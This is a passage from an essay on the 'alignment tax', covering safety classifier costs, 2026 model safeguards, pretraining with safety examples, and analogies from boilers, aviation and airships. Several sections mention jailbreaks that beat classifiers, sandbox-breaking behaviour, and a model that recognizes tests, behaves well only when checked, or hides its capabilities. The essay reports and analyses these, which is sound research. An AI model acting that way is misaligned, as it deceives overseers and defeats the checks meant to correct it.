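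Sun and colleagues, who defined the alignment tax by test scores, tried a similar correction on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. It improved the models' overall results, but the main average combines safety with ability, so it doesn't isolate the tax. An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), covered work up to June 2025 and found that repairs had reduced the loss but not quite eliminated it.

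Apart from InstructGPT and the full DeepSeek-R1, all these results come from small open models. They show that researchers can repair much of the damage in such models, but the commercial models most people use may have lost less in the first place.

### Safety examples in pretraining

Developers usually add safety training at the end of a model's training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues instead added safety examples to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well.

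Each model then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On topics the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. A smaller gap remained after both models went through the same later training.

The safety measure lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, but the score for following instructions did not change.

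Adding the documents late halved the loss of ability, to about two points. In the cheapest version, Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the invented documents. This increased the training text by less than 0.2% and used about a tenth as many of the documents as including them throughout training. After later training, this version chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout.

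The differences are small, and the researchers trained each model only once because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. Two models trained on the same data in a different order might also differ by a point or two. The study compares methods with each other, so it doesn't show a cost falling over time.

### Classifiers against misuse

Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have the clearest record of added computing and wrongly refused requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding one method that defeated it on every test question. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took so much computing power that it might have been impractical.

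| Version | Extra computing power | Refusals of harmless requests | Traffic used for the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | High | High | – |
| February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations (refusals) |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% | Claude Opus 4.0 (computing), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (refusals) |

Part of the first saving came from using a smaller model. The accompanying paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explains that Anthropic built the February 2025 classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

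The second saving came from a redesign. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company first made its classifier more thorough by having it read each answer together with the question. This improved protection but took 50% more computing power, which would have raised an overhead of 23.7% to about 36%. Anthropic then put a much cheaper check in front of it. The cheap check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the thorough classifier. The average overhead is

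average overhead = a + p × b

where a is the overhead of the cheap check, b is the overhead of the thorough one and p is the share of exchanges that reach it. Suppose the cheap check adds 0.1%, the thorough one adds 36%, and 2% of exchanges go on to the second stage. The average is then 0.1% + 0.02 × 36%, or 0.82%.

The first check needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. It can also be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so most users never notice it.

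The two versions guarded different models, which could distort the comparison, because a classifier that takes a fixed amount of computing adds a smaller percentage to a larger model. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new system, reports that the system needs 3.5% as much extra computing as the old one. Since 3.5% of the old system's 23.7% is about 0.8%, the change of model probably explains little of the fall.

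The fall in refusals is less certain. The earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic found that it was not statistically significant. The later figure comes from a month of traffic on another model. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop, but the true earlier increase could have been considerably larger or smaller than 0.38 points.

The standard of protection seems to have stayed the same or risen. During a week-long public test in February 2025, one participant found a method that defeated the older system on all eight test questions. Testers spent 1,700 hours on the newer system without finding such a method. The tests of the two systems differed, but this protection, like web encryption, became cheaper to run while apparently getting stronger.

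These percentages exclude the fixed cost of developing and testing the classifiers. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for the public test alone, and the more successful participants spent about 3,700 hours on it.

### Safeguards on the newest models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it decided that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons might no longer be enough, so it added classifiers that covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This usually inconvenienced users less than a refusal, because they still got an answer.

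At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% refusal rate from January, which is a share of requests, because a session can contain many of them. If each session had 50 requests and each affected session had one diversion, 5% of sessions would be 0.1% of requests.

Anthropic knew that it was diverting many harmless questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company in effect accepted a greater loss of performance to avoid that delay.

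It changed the safeguards several times over the next five months. The table also draws on *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
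|---|---|---|
| July | New cybersecurity classifier in Fable 5 | Blocks a known way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases |
| August | More precise biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology diversions |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) |

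The July change raised the safety target. Anthropic also lost sales, because Fable 5 had been unavailable after the US government imposed export controls in response to that bypass of the safeguards.

The later changes lowered the burden on users. If the August and November figures come from similar traffic, and Fable 5.1 kept the August improvement, biology diversions fell to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60). Axios also reports an 85% fall in biology interventions for Fable 5.1, but this is probably the same August change.

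Whether the target stayed the same depends on how one defines it. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests, including questions it considered very likely harmless, as a safety margin. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier to allow questions about symptoms or lab results. Fable continued to divert work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the target is to stop harmful and ambiguous requests, Anthropic met roughly the same target while blocking fewer harmless questions, but if it includes the safety margin, Anthropic relaxed it. Pogorelec reports that the company considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as before.

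Anthropic also sells approved organizations a version of each model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos. Comparing the two versions shows how the safeguards alone affect ability. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger reports from Anthropic's results that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, even though the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

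*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Fable 5's accuracy on a difficult set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. Opus 4.8 would probably have answered many of the diverted questions correctly, so the testers may have counted blocked questions as wrong.

On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of those too, the safeguards lowered the overall score by 0.8 points. The same safeguards can therefore have little effect on most users but make the model nearly useless for a biologist.

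Some customers found the interventions annoying enough to look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. Leike expected even a modest performance tax to create this kind of competitive pressure.

Safety measures also have costs that don't show up in counts of blocked requests. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, and some business customers may consider this a loss of privacy. Opus 5 customers also pay for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model writes anything, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

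The price of Fable fell from $10 per million input tokens in June to $8 in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows. That price covers the whole service, so it does not show what the classifiers cost. All the classifier figures also concern one company's models, and most come from that company.

### The unmeasured cost of assurance

These figures cover classifiers, refusals and changes in measured behaviour, but not the work of showing that a highly capable system has the goals its developers intended. That work could be the largest part of the alignment tax.

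A model can change its behaviour on a test after very little training. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse harmful requests effectively. This is encouraging for anyone who wants refusals without much training, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave in situations unlike those examples.

The pretraining experiment came closer to measuring goals, since its scenarios involved deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power. But the models only chose between two written options. Tice and colleagues warn that this measures what a model tends to choose, not what it would do, and that their models were too small to attempt long tasks.

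Anthropic became less certain about alignment in the same months that it made its misuse safeguards less burdensome. In its safety report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. More precise classifiers do not reduce that uncertainty, and nobody yet knows how much reducing it would cost.

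## Whether AI resembles the industries where safety became cheap

Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper to run by redesigning them, much as engineers had done with antilock brakes and aircraft maintenance. The third premise of the argument from other industries is that the same mechanisms will lower the cost of AI safety in general. Those mechanisms worked well only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of those conditions much better than others.

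| Condition | How it lowers the cost of safety | An industry that had it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable design, used many times | Spreads fixed costs and builds up evidence | Airliners |
| Failures that people can see, survive and study | Shows which measures work and which to drop | Aircraft maintenance |
| A measurable safety target | Lets engineers check that a cheaper method is as good | Engine shutdown limits |
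| Hazards that do not adapt | Keeps old protections working | Car crashes |
| Time to learn | Allows several redesigns before the stakes rise | Aviation |

Nuclear construction mostly lacked the first condition, and its costs rose.

### What steam boilers taught

In a paper from the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, compared software with high-pressure steam engines (reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). In the late 18th century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton sold engines that used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but Watt thought the danger of explosion was unacceptable.

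Watt's engine was safer than high-pressure engines but less powerful, so it had something like an alignment tax. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers, many with little training, began selling high-pressure engines. Watt could warn the public about them, but he could not stop customers from buying them.

A boiler exploded at Greenwich in September 1803. According to a history quoted in *why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy who had learned to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve.

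Engineers fitted more safety valves, along with lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson explains that engineers did not yet understand how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. In the United States, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

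The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying why boilers exploded, with the US government's first research grant for technology. Its experiments disproved several popular theories and produced guidelines for building safer boilers. Congress passed an effective steamboat law in 1852, almost 50 years after the Greenwich explosion, but the law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. American engineers eventually adopted uniform boiler codes.

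Leveson gives accident counts but no record of costs, so we can't count boilers as a case where safety became cheap. They do show that a simple safety device can be on sale for decades before anyone knows how to make the whole machine safe. Anyone who used the price of an early safety valve to estimate the cost of a safe boiler would have greatly underestimated it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may be similar, since researchers can change what a model does without fully understanding why it does it.

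Boiler codes worked partly because they came after the research. Leveson warns that badly written rules can raise costs without adding much safety. British insulation rules for high-voltage electricity, for example, were stricter than necessary, and critics blamed them for making installations expensive. Many British engineers replied that the rules also prevented fires and injuries.

### A stable design used many times

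Like other software, a trained AI model costs almost nothing to copy, and the same safety work covers every copy. If a developer spends $100 million making a model safe, and the model answers 50 billion requests before the developer replaces it, the safety work costs 0.2 cents per request. A carmaker that spent the same amount on safety for a car that sold 300,000 units would have to recover about $333 from each.

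Heavy use also produces evidence quickly. A fault that appears once in a million requests would appear about 50,000 times in 50 billion requests. By comparison, a type of aircraft engine could qualify for long ocean routes on a record of only about five shutdowns.

But developers replace models often, and a new one can behave in ways nobody intended. Downer attributes the reliability of airliners partly to manufacturers keeping each design close to the last. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, 2023) warns that new kinds of aircraft may have hazards nobody has thought of, even though aviation has a century of experience.

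This problem remains when developers reuse old work. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) traces the loss to errors in guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software grew too large for the space set aside for it. An AI developer that reuses its safety training data, as OpenAI did, still has to check whether the method works on the new model.

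Copying a model also copies its faults. A developer could have several models check one another, but this helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Leveson describes a similar idea in aircraft software, where separate teams write versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases, independently, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. If a tenth of those failures affect all three at once, it will be wrong about 100 times in a million. Experiments cast doubt on whether separately written programs fail independently. AI models that learn from much of the same text could also fail together.

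### Failures that people can see and survive

Most AI failures are much less deadly than a plane crash. According to Breaking Defense, companies can fix software much faster than a flawed physical prototype, and software failures have rarely killed anyone, though this changes as AI begins to control vehicles. The aviation industry learned from deadly accidents. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the number of deaths in civil aviation accidents at about 185,000, and recommends that AI companies share safety data as airlines do. They could then learn from many small failures without waiting for a disaster.

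Failure records also tell engineers which safety measures they can safely drop. Airlines stopped overhauling many parts after years of data showed that the overhauls did not help. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had no comparable evidence when they removed its hardware safety interlocks and relied on software. Removing the interlocks also looked like a saving until the machine gave patients massive overdoses in seven accidents between 1985 and 1987. The company then put hardware protection back.

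In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the most dangerous AI failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. They compare building it to launching a space probe, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Book Review*. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they can't bring it back for repairs after launch. Researchers can likewise experiment on weaker AI systems, but those experiments may be a poor guide to the first superintelligent one.

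NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably failed because of a fault its engineers knew about. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, they knew that the touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not include this. The software probably treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

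NASA learned from that loss and in 2008 landed Phoenix, a probe of closely related design. Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed superintelligence would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt. Their comparison also depends on a sharp difference between the last system people can correct and the first one they can't. If AI improves in small steps, the failures of slightly weaker systems could serve as warnings.

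Mowshowitz thinks their conclusion is probably right, but notes that their disaster scenario assumes that copies of the AI work together, that the AI gains a large lead over its rivals, and that people do not notice in time to organize a response. The scenario would be different if other AI systems of similar ability obstructed the AI.

Kraus (2025) is less persuaded, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* treats the book's thesis as unproven. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The theory is hard to falsify if only the final system counts as a test, because good behaviour by every earlier system is then no evidence against it. That doesn't make the theory false, since the same is partly true of a probe before launch. Researchers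 could still test a weaker version of the claim by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models keep working on the next without major repairs.

Some failures are survivable but hard to see. Mowshowitz recounts the book's example of leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for a long time despite clear warning signs, because nobody had definitive proof of harm. AI could cause similarly slow damage, for instance by making people trust online information less. Developers might miss the problem even with billions of uses to study.

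### A measurable target

Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer who helped develop a system that prevents mid-air collisions, explains in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* that what counts as safe depends on the application. In aviation, safety has a physical definition, so engineers can check whether two aircraft stayed far enough apart.

AI developers can measure some targets just as clearly, and often at much lower cost, because they can repeat a test millions of times, which an aircraft maker can't do with crash tests. If no test fails, it takes about 3/p tests to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. To show with that confidence that a model gives a certain dangerous answer less than once in a million requests, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. At one cent each, they cost $30,000.

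The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody could test all the meaningful ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, makes this point and adds that experts may not agree on whether a given system is safe.

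Simple designs are easier to check. Leveson compares two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. The Canadian system had about 6,000 lines of plain code, which engineers could verify with formal methods as well as ordinary tests. The British system had 100,000 lines and was too complex for the advanced verification methods of the time. AI can now help verify much larger programs, but a large model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a full specification of how it should behave.

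Without a clear target, safety can appear to get cheaper because the standard has slipped. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives, and that this lowers safety thresholds for military AI. A company that writes its own definition of safety can cut its costs by choosing one that is easier to meet. A regulator comparing AI safety costs over time would therefore need to keep the test and the required score the same, as the scrubber study did by pricing the removal of 90% of the sulphur dioxide.

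### Hazards that adapt

Airbags protect against crashes that don't adapt to them, while AI safeguards face attackers who change their methods in response. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this lesson from computer security, where an attacker with enough time can find the one case in billions that a defence fails to cover. If one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, ten million ordinary requests would have only a 1% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

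Safety can become cheap even when the hazard adapts. Web encryption came to need little computing power while attackers kept improving, and a software company can update millions of copies as soon as it has a fix. The hazard from steam engines was adaptive too, because operators found ways to override the valves, yet boilers eventually became much safer. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet, provided its assumptions hold.

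With AI, the product itself could also adapt to the test. Developers train models to score well, and a model that can recognize a test might behave well only while people are checking. Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A car's exhaust is easy to measure anywhere, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure a model's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an AI could at some point have a reason to hide its capabilities.

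### Time to learn

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument that people will have time to adjust. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, which each happen at their own speed. They argue that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators move slowly. Aalborg University summarizes their view as gradual change over decades, with existing institutions able to keep AI under human control.

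They have kept to this position since. They published a companion guide in September 2025 and are expanding the essay into a book. In slides for the World Bank based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and useful products. The essay also argues that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. If that is right, the space-probe comparison doesn't apply, and AI safety can develop by trial and error as aviation safety did.

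*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that's so, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenges the essay more directly. It argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human ability for long, partly because giving a system ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips.

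Slow adoption protects people from some hazards but not others. A hospital can wait ten years before letting an AI system choose treatments, while the maintainers of a software library can't make attackers wait before using AI to find its flaws. Claude Mythos Preview flagged thousands of possible software flaws in 2026. AI companies can also use new models in their own research without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing for accidents in regulated industries, and weaker for attacks and for AI companies' internal use of their models.

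Yudkowsky and Soares use the Chernobyl reactor as an example of a system that leaves no time for correction. Such systems have fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications. At Chernobyl, a rise in power boiled more of the cooling water, which raised the power further, and the operators lost control within seconds. They worry that AI could help build better AI, which would improve the next system even faster.

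AI could also speed up safety research. Suppose an industry takes 50 years to become safe, and researchers spend 25 of those years analysing problems and 25 waiting for enough operating experience. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the total falls to 27.5 years. Running thousands of copies of an AI system at once could shorten the wait as well, though it would not reveal a harm that takes ten years to develop.

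However, the same assistance speeds up work on more capable AI. If both kinds of research become ten times faster, safety researchers get as many attempts between generations of AI as before, but legislators and regulators have a tenth of the time. Congress took almost 50 years to pass an effective steamboat law when engineers were improving engines without AI's help.

### What makes companies pay

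Even if researchers have enough time, a company must be willing to pay for what they find. Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation found little sign that competition would push companies to neglect safety. Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary* that aviation companies were starting with less dangerous uses of AI, such as route planning and predicting when parts need maintenance. The industry also discourages companies from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

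Gupta's account of Hunt's study includes two claims about cost. Certification takes so long that companies wait years for a return, which is hard on those short of cash. Companies that pay early can later use AI in safety-critical work, which gives them an advantage over those that didn't. Both claims are about when companies pay and what they get for it, so neither implies that the safety measures themselves become cheaper. The findings are also rather optimistic about incentives, given how much Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for the 737 MAX.

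Askell and colleagues expect responsible AI development to take money and time that companies may never recover, because safer products generally need more research and testing and leave companies fewer options. They argue that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market first, don't race to cut corners because regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe products expensive. Askell and colleagues do not claim that safety gets cheaper as an industry matures. They think these pressures are weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge its safety and many of its harms fall on other people.

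They describe the problem as a choice between being careful and being careless. A company does better by being careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *p* is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. The company's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if only the company is, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is.

To illustrate the effect of a safety cost, suppose the payoffs before safety costs are a = 10, b = 2, c = 9 and d = 4, and a safety cost of t is subtracted from a careful company's payoff. Being careful is then the better choice if p is greater than (2 + t)/3.

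| Safety cost, t | Penalty for being careless | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 1.2 | 0 | No amount is enough |

Cutting the safety cost by 0.6 has the same effect as penalizing careless companies by 0.6. So if we know only that companies now buy a safety measure, we can't tell whether the measure became cheaper or carelessness became more expensive.

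### The industries that disappeared

People who compare AI with other industries usually choose ones that still exist, which can make cheap safety look more common than it is. Suppose safety becomes cheap in ten of 20 new industries, and eight of those ten survive, but only two of the other ten do. Someone who studies only the survivors will find that safety became cheap in 80% of them, although the figure for all 20 industries is 50%.

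The warnings also rest on selected cases. Yudkowsky and Soares chose Chernobyl and lost space probes because these had failed, and a list of disasters is weak evidence of how often careful engineering succeeds.

Passenger airships are a useful check because they looked safe before they went out of use. Between 1910 and 1914 the German airline DELAG carried more than 10,000 paying passengers without a death. The *Graf Zeppelin*, which first flew in 1928, travelled over a million miles without killing a passenger. But the British airship R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, and the fire that destroyed the *Hindenburg* in 1937 killed 36.

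Engineers already knew they could prevent such fires by filling airships with helium, which does not burn, instead of hydrogen. Helium had been a laboratory curiosity before the First World War, but American producers had since learned to extract it from natural gas at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Measured by the price of helium, airship safety had become much cheaper.

The performance penalty remained, because helium lifts about 7% less than hydrogen. If an airship can lift 200 tonnes with hydrogen, and its structure, engines, fuel and crew weigh 180 tonnes, it has 20 tonnes left for paying passengers and cargo. With helium, the total lift falls by 14 tonnes, so the payload drops by 70%, to six tonnes.

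Supply was also a problem, because the United States produced nearly all the world's helium and refused to sell it to Germany in 1938. Helium did not protect airships from bad weather either. The US Navy's helium-filled *Akron* crashed in a storm in 1933, killing 73 people.

Airships met few of the conditions that helped other industries. Companies built only a few of each design, so one accident could destroy a large part of the fleet. Early airliners crashed too, but each carried fewer people, and manufacturers could build hundreds of similar aircraft and correct the faults they found. Aeroplanes were also becoming faster and flying further, so they might have replaced airships even if helium had been free and plentiful. The airship industry ended before engineers could find out whether a better design would make safety affordable.

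## Projecting the alignment tax forward

If the alignment tax fell through repetition alone, its learning rate would determine how much output AI developers would need for a given reduction. They can use that figure to calculate how much they would depend on better designs to bring the tax down to an acceptable level.

### How far repetition could lower the tax

If unit cost falls by a fraction L with each doubling of cumulative output, a tenfold fall in cost takes

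doublings = log(0.1) / log(1 − L)

| Learning rate | Where researchers found it | Doublings for a tenfold fall | Growth in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Driver airbags | 32 | 3.6 billion times |
| 11% | Scrubbers for sulphur dioxide | 20 | 890,000 times |
| 13% | Antilock brakes | 17 | 95,000 times |
| 20% | Aircraft assembly | 10 | 1,300 times |

(The last column uses unrounded doublings.) A company whose cumulative output doubles every year would need about ten years to cut costs tenfold at the fastest of these rates and 32 at the slowest. Because doublings are counted from past output, a carmaker that has already fitted a million airbags would have to fit 3.6 quadrillion to make them ten times cheaper through practice.

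The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers has already fallen faster than any of these rates would allow. A new design cut it from 23.7% to about 1% in 11 months. At a learning rate of 20%, the same drop would have taken 14 doublings of output, to nearly 19,000 times the original level.

A large, quick fall in the alignment tax would therefore have to come mainly from redesign, which we can't forecast from past cost curves. A long record can show how often an industry found a much cheaper method, but not when it will find the next one.

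### What counts as output

A developer's forecast can change greatly depending on whether it counts the models it has trained or the requests they have answered. Suppose the tax halves while the developer goes from four models to eight, and from one billion requests to 32 billion. The learning rate is 50% if the developer counts models, which doubled once, and 13% if it counts requests, which doubled five times. If it expects to reach 16 models and 64 billion requests next year, both counts will double once more, so it would forecast a further fall of 50% using models or 13% using requests.

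Requests are probably the better measure of experience for a classifier, since its makers learn from the traffic it screens. Models seem better for safety training, which developers carry out once per model, but experience with one model may not help with the next. *The structure of technological learning* lists this among the main uncertainties for any new technology, since nobody knows in advance whether lessons from one variant will apply to others. It adds that a new technology's learning rate is very uncertain and sometimes impossible to estimate from data.

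Research is a third candidate. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a curve based only on production credits production with savings that came from research. One remedy is to give each its own exponent:

cost = a × Q^(−b) × R^(−c)

Here Q is cumulative output, R is cumulative research spending, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. Suppose Q and R both double every year and cost falls by 20% a year. A one-factor curve attributes the whole 20% to output. But the same data would fit if doubling output saved only 10% and doubling research saved 11% (0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80). In that case, if the company stopped its research, costs would fall half as fast as the one-factor curve implies. The two-factor curve can separate the two effects only if output and research have grown at different rates, and in AI they have probably grown together.

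A forecaster also has to assume how long output will keep growing. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so their growth has to slow before then. If the cost of solar electricity keeps falling with time, it will be about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, but if it depends on output, it will be $12–15. AI use can't keep doubling every year forever either.

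### Parts of the tax that may not fall

The same study of renewable energy found that one component whose cost doesn't fall can limit the total savings. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, vary a lot between countries but have not fallen on average in almost three decades. If both trends continue, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will never get much below $35. The forecast has no such floor for solar, because installation costs have fallen about as fast as panel costs.

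The difference probably arose because manufacturers made turbines cheaper per unit of power largely by making them bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels stayed about the same size. AI could have a similar problem if larger models give customers more for their money but are harder to check. The cost of refusing dangerous requests could then fall towards zero while the cost of assurance, the work of showing that a model has the intended goals, kept the total from falling as far.

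Developers might lower the average alignment tax without making any safety measure cheaper. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes reserving expensive, specialized AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If using these agents adds 1,000% to the cost of 1% of tasks and nothing to the cost of the rest, the average tax is 10%.

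That calculation assumes all tasks use the same amount of computing power. If the riskiest 1% of tasks use 20% of the computing power, which is plausible for long research projects, the tax rises to 200%. The approach also depends on recognizing dangerous tasks beforehand. That may be feasible for questions about weapons, but a model with hidden goals could do harm during a task that looks routine.

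### A safety target that rises with capability

All the calculations so far hold the safety target fixed. When learning is slow, even a small rise in the target can violate the fourth premise of the argument from other industries, that the target will not rise faster than costs fall. At a learning rate of 7%, the total cost rises if the amount of protection grows by more than 7.5% per doubling of output. If the amount of protection has to grow tenfold over ten doublings, a learning rate of 20% leaves the total cost about 7% higher than it began, while a rate of 7% leaves it nearly five times as high.

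Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* defines the safety tax as total investment in safety divided by total investment in capability, and describes how the required tax might change as a technology becomes more powerful. The required tax depends on whether a problem stays solved, as with fire-resistant materials, or needs continuing work, as with computer security. For many problems, engineers solve the major part but a smaller cost remains forever.

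The table illustrates each type with invented figures for the safety spending needed.

| Total spent on capability | Solved once | Continuing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (1%) |
| $10 billion | $2 billion (20%) | $1 billion (10%) | $5 billion (50%) |
| $100 billion | $2 billion (2%) | $20 billion (20%) | $15 billion (15%) |
| $1,000 billion | $2 billion (0.2%) | $300 billion (30%) | $100 billion (10%) |

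Cotton-Barratt expects safety costs for most dangerous technologies to follow something like the mixed column, peaking in the middle. Weak technologies need little protection, and mature ones need only routine safety measures because researchers have nothing important left to discover. In between, developers have to pay for both research and protection.

A learning curve with a constant rate can't represent this path, because it only rises or only falls. It would project a rising tax if fitted to the first two rows of the mixed column and a falling tax if fitted to the last two. The cost of scrubbers also peaked, rising as much as fivefold before it began to fall.

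Whether developers will pay the tax probably depends most on how high it peaks. Cotton-Barratt thinks a tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage, while one that reached 1,000 times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to prepare for, and a long one is harder to keep paying for. The long-run level matters too, because competitors eventually have time to exploit any lasting difference in cost.

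The prediction of a peak comes from general reasoning, without cost data. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a technology could have several peaks, or none above the long-run level if researchers finish the safety work early. The required spending also depends on how much risk people will tolerate. When engineers understand a problem well, a stricter standard may cost only slightly more. Nobody knows how hard the problem is for AI, so reducing the risk to 1% could cost far more than reducing it to 10%.

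Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems would have fewer ways to cause a global catastrophe, and much stronger ones would arrive after researchers had learned more about aligning them. If that is right, we can infer little about the height of the peak from a fall in the tax on today's models.

### Measuring how the burden grows

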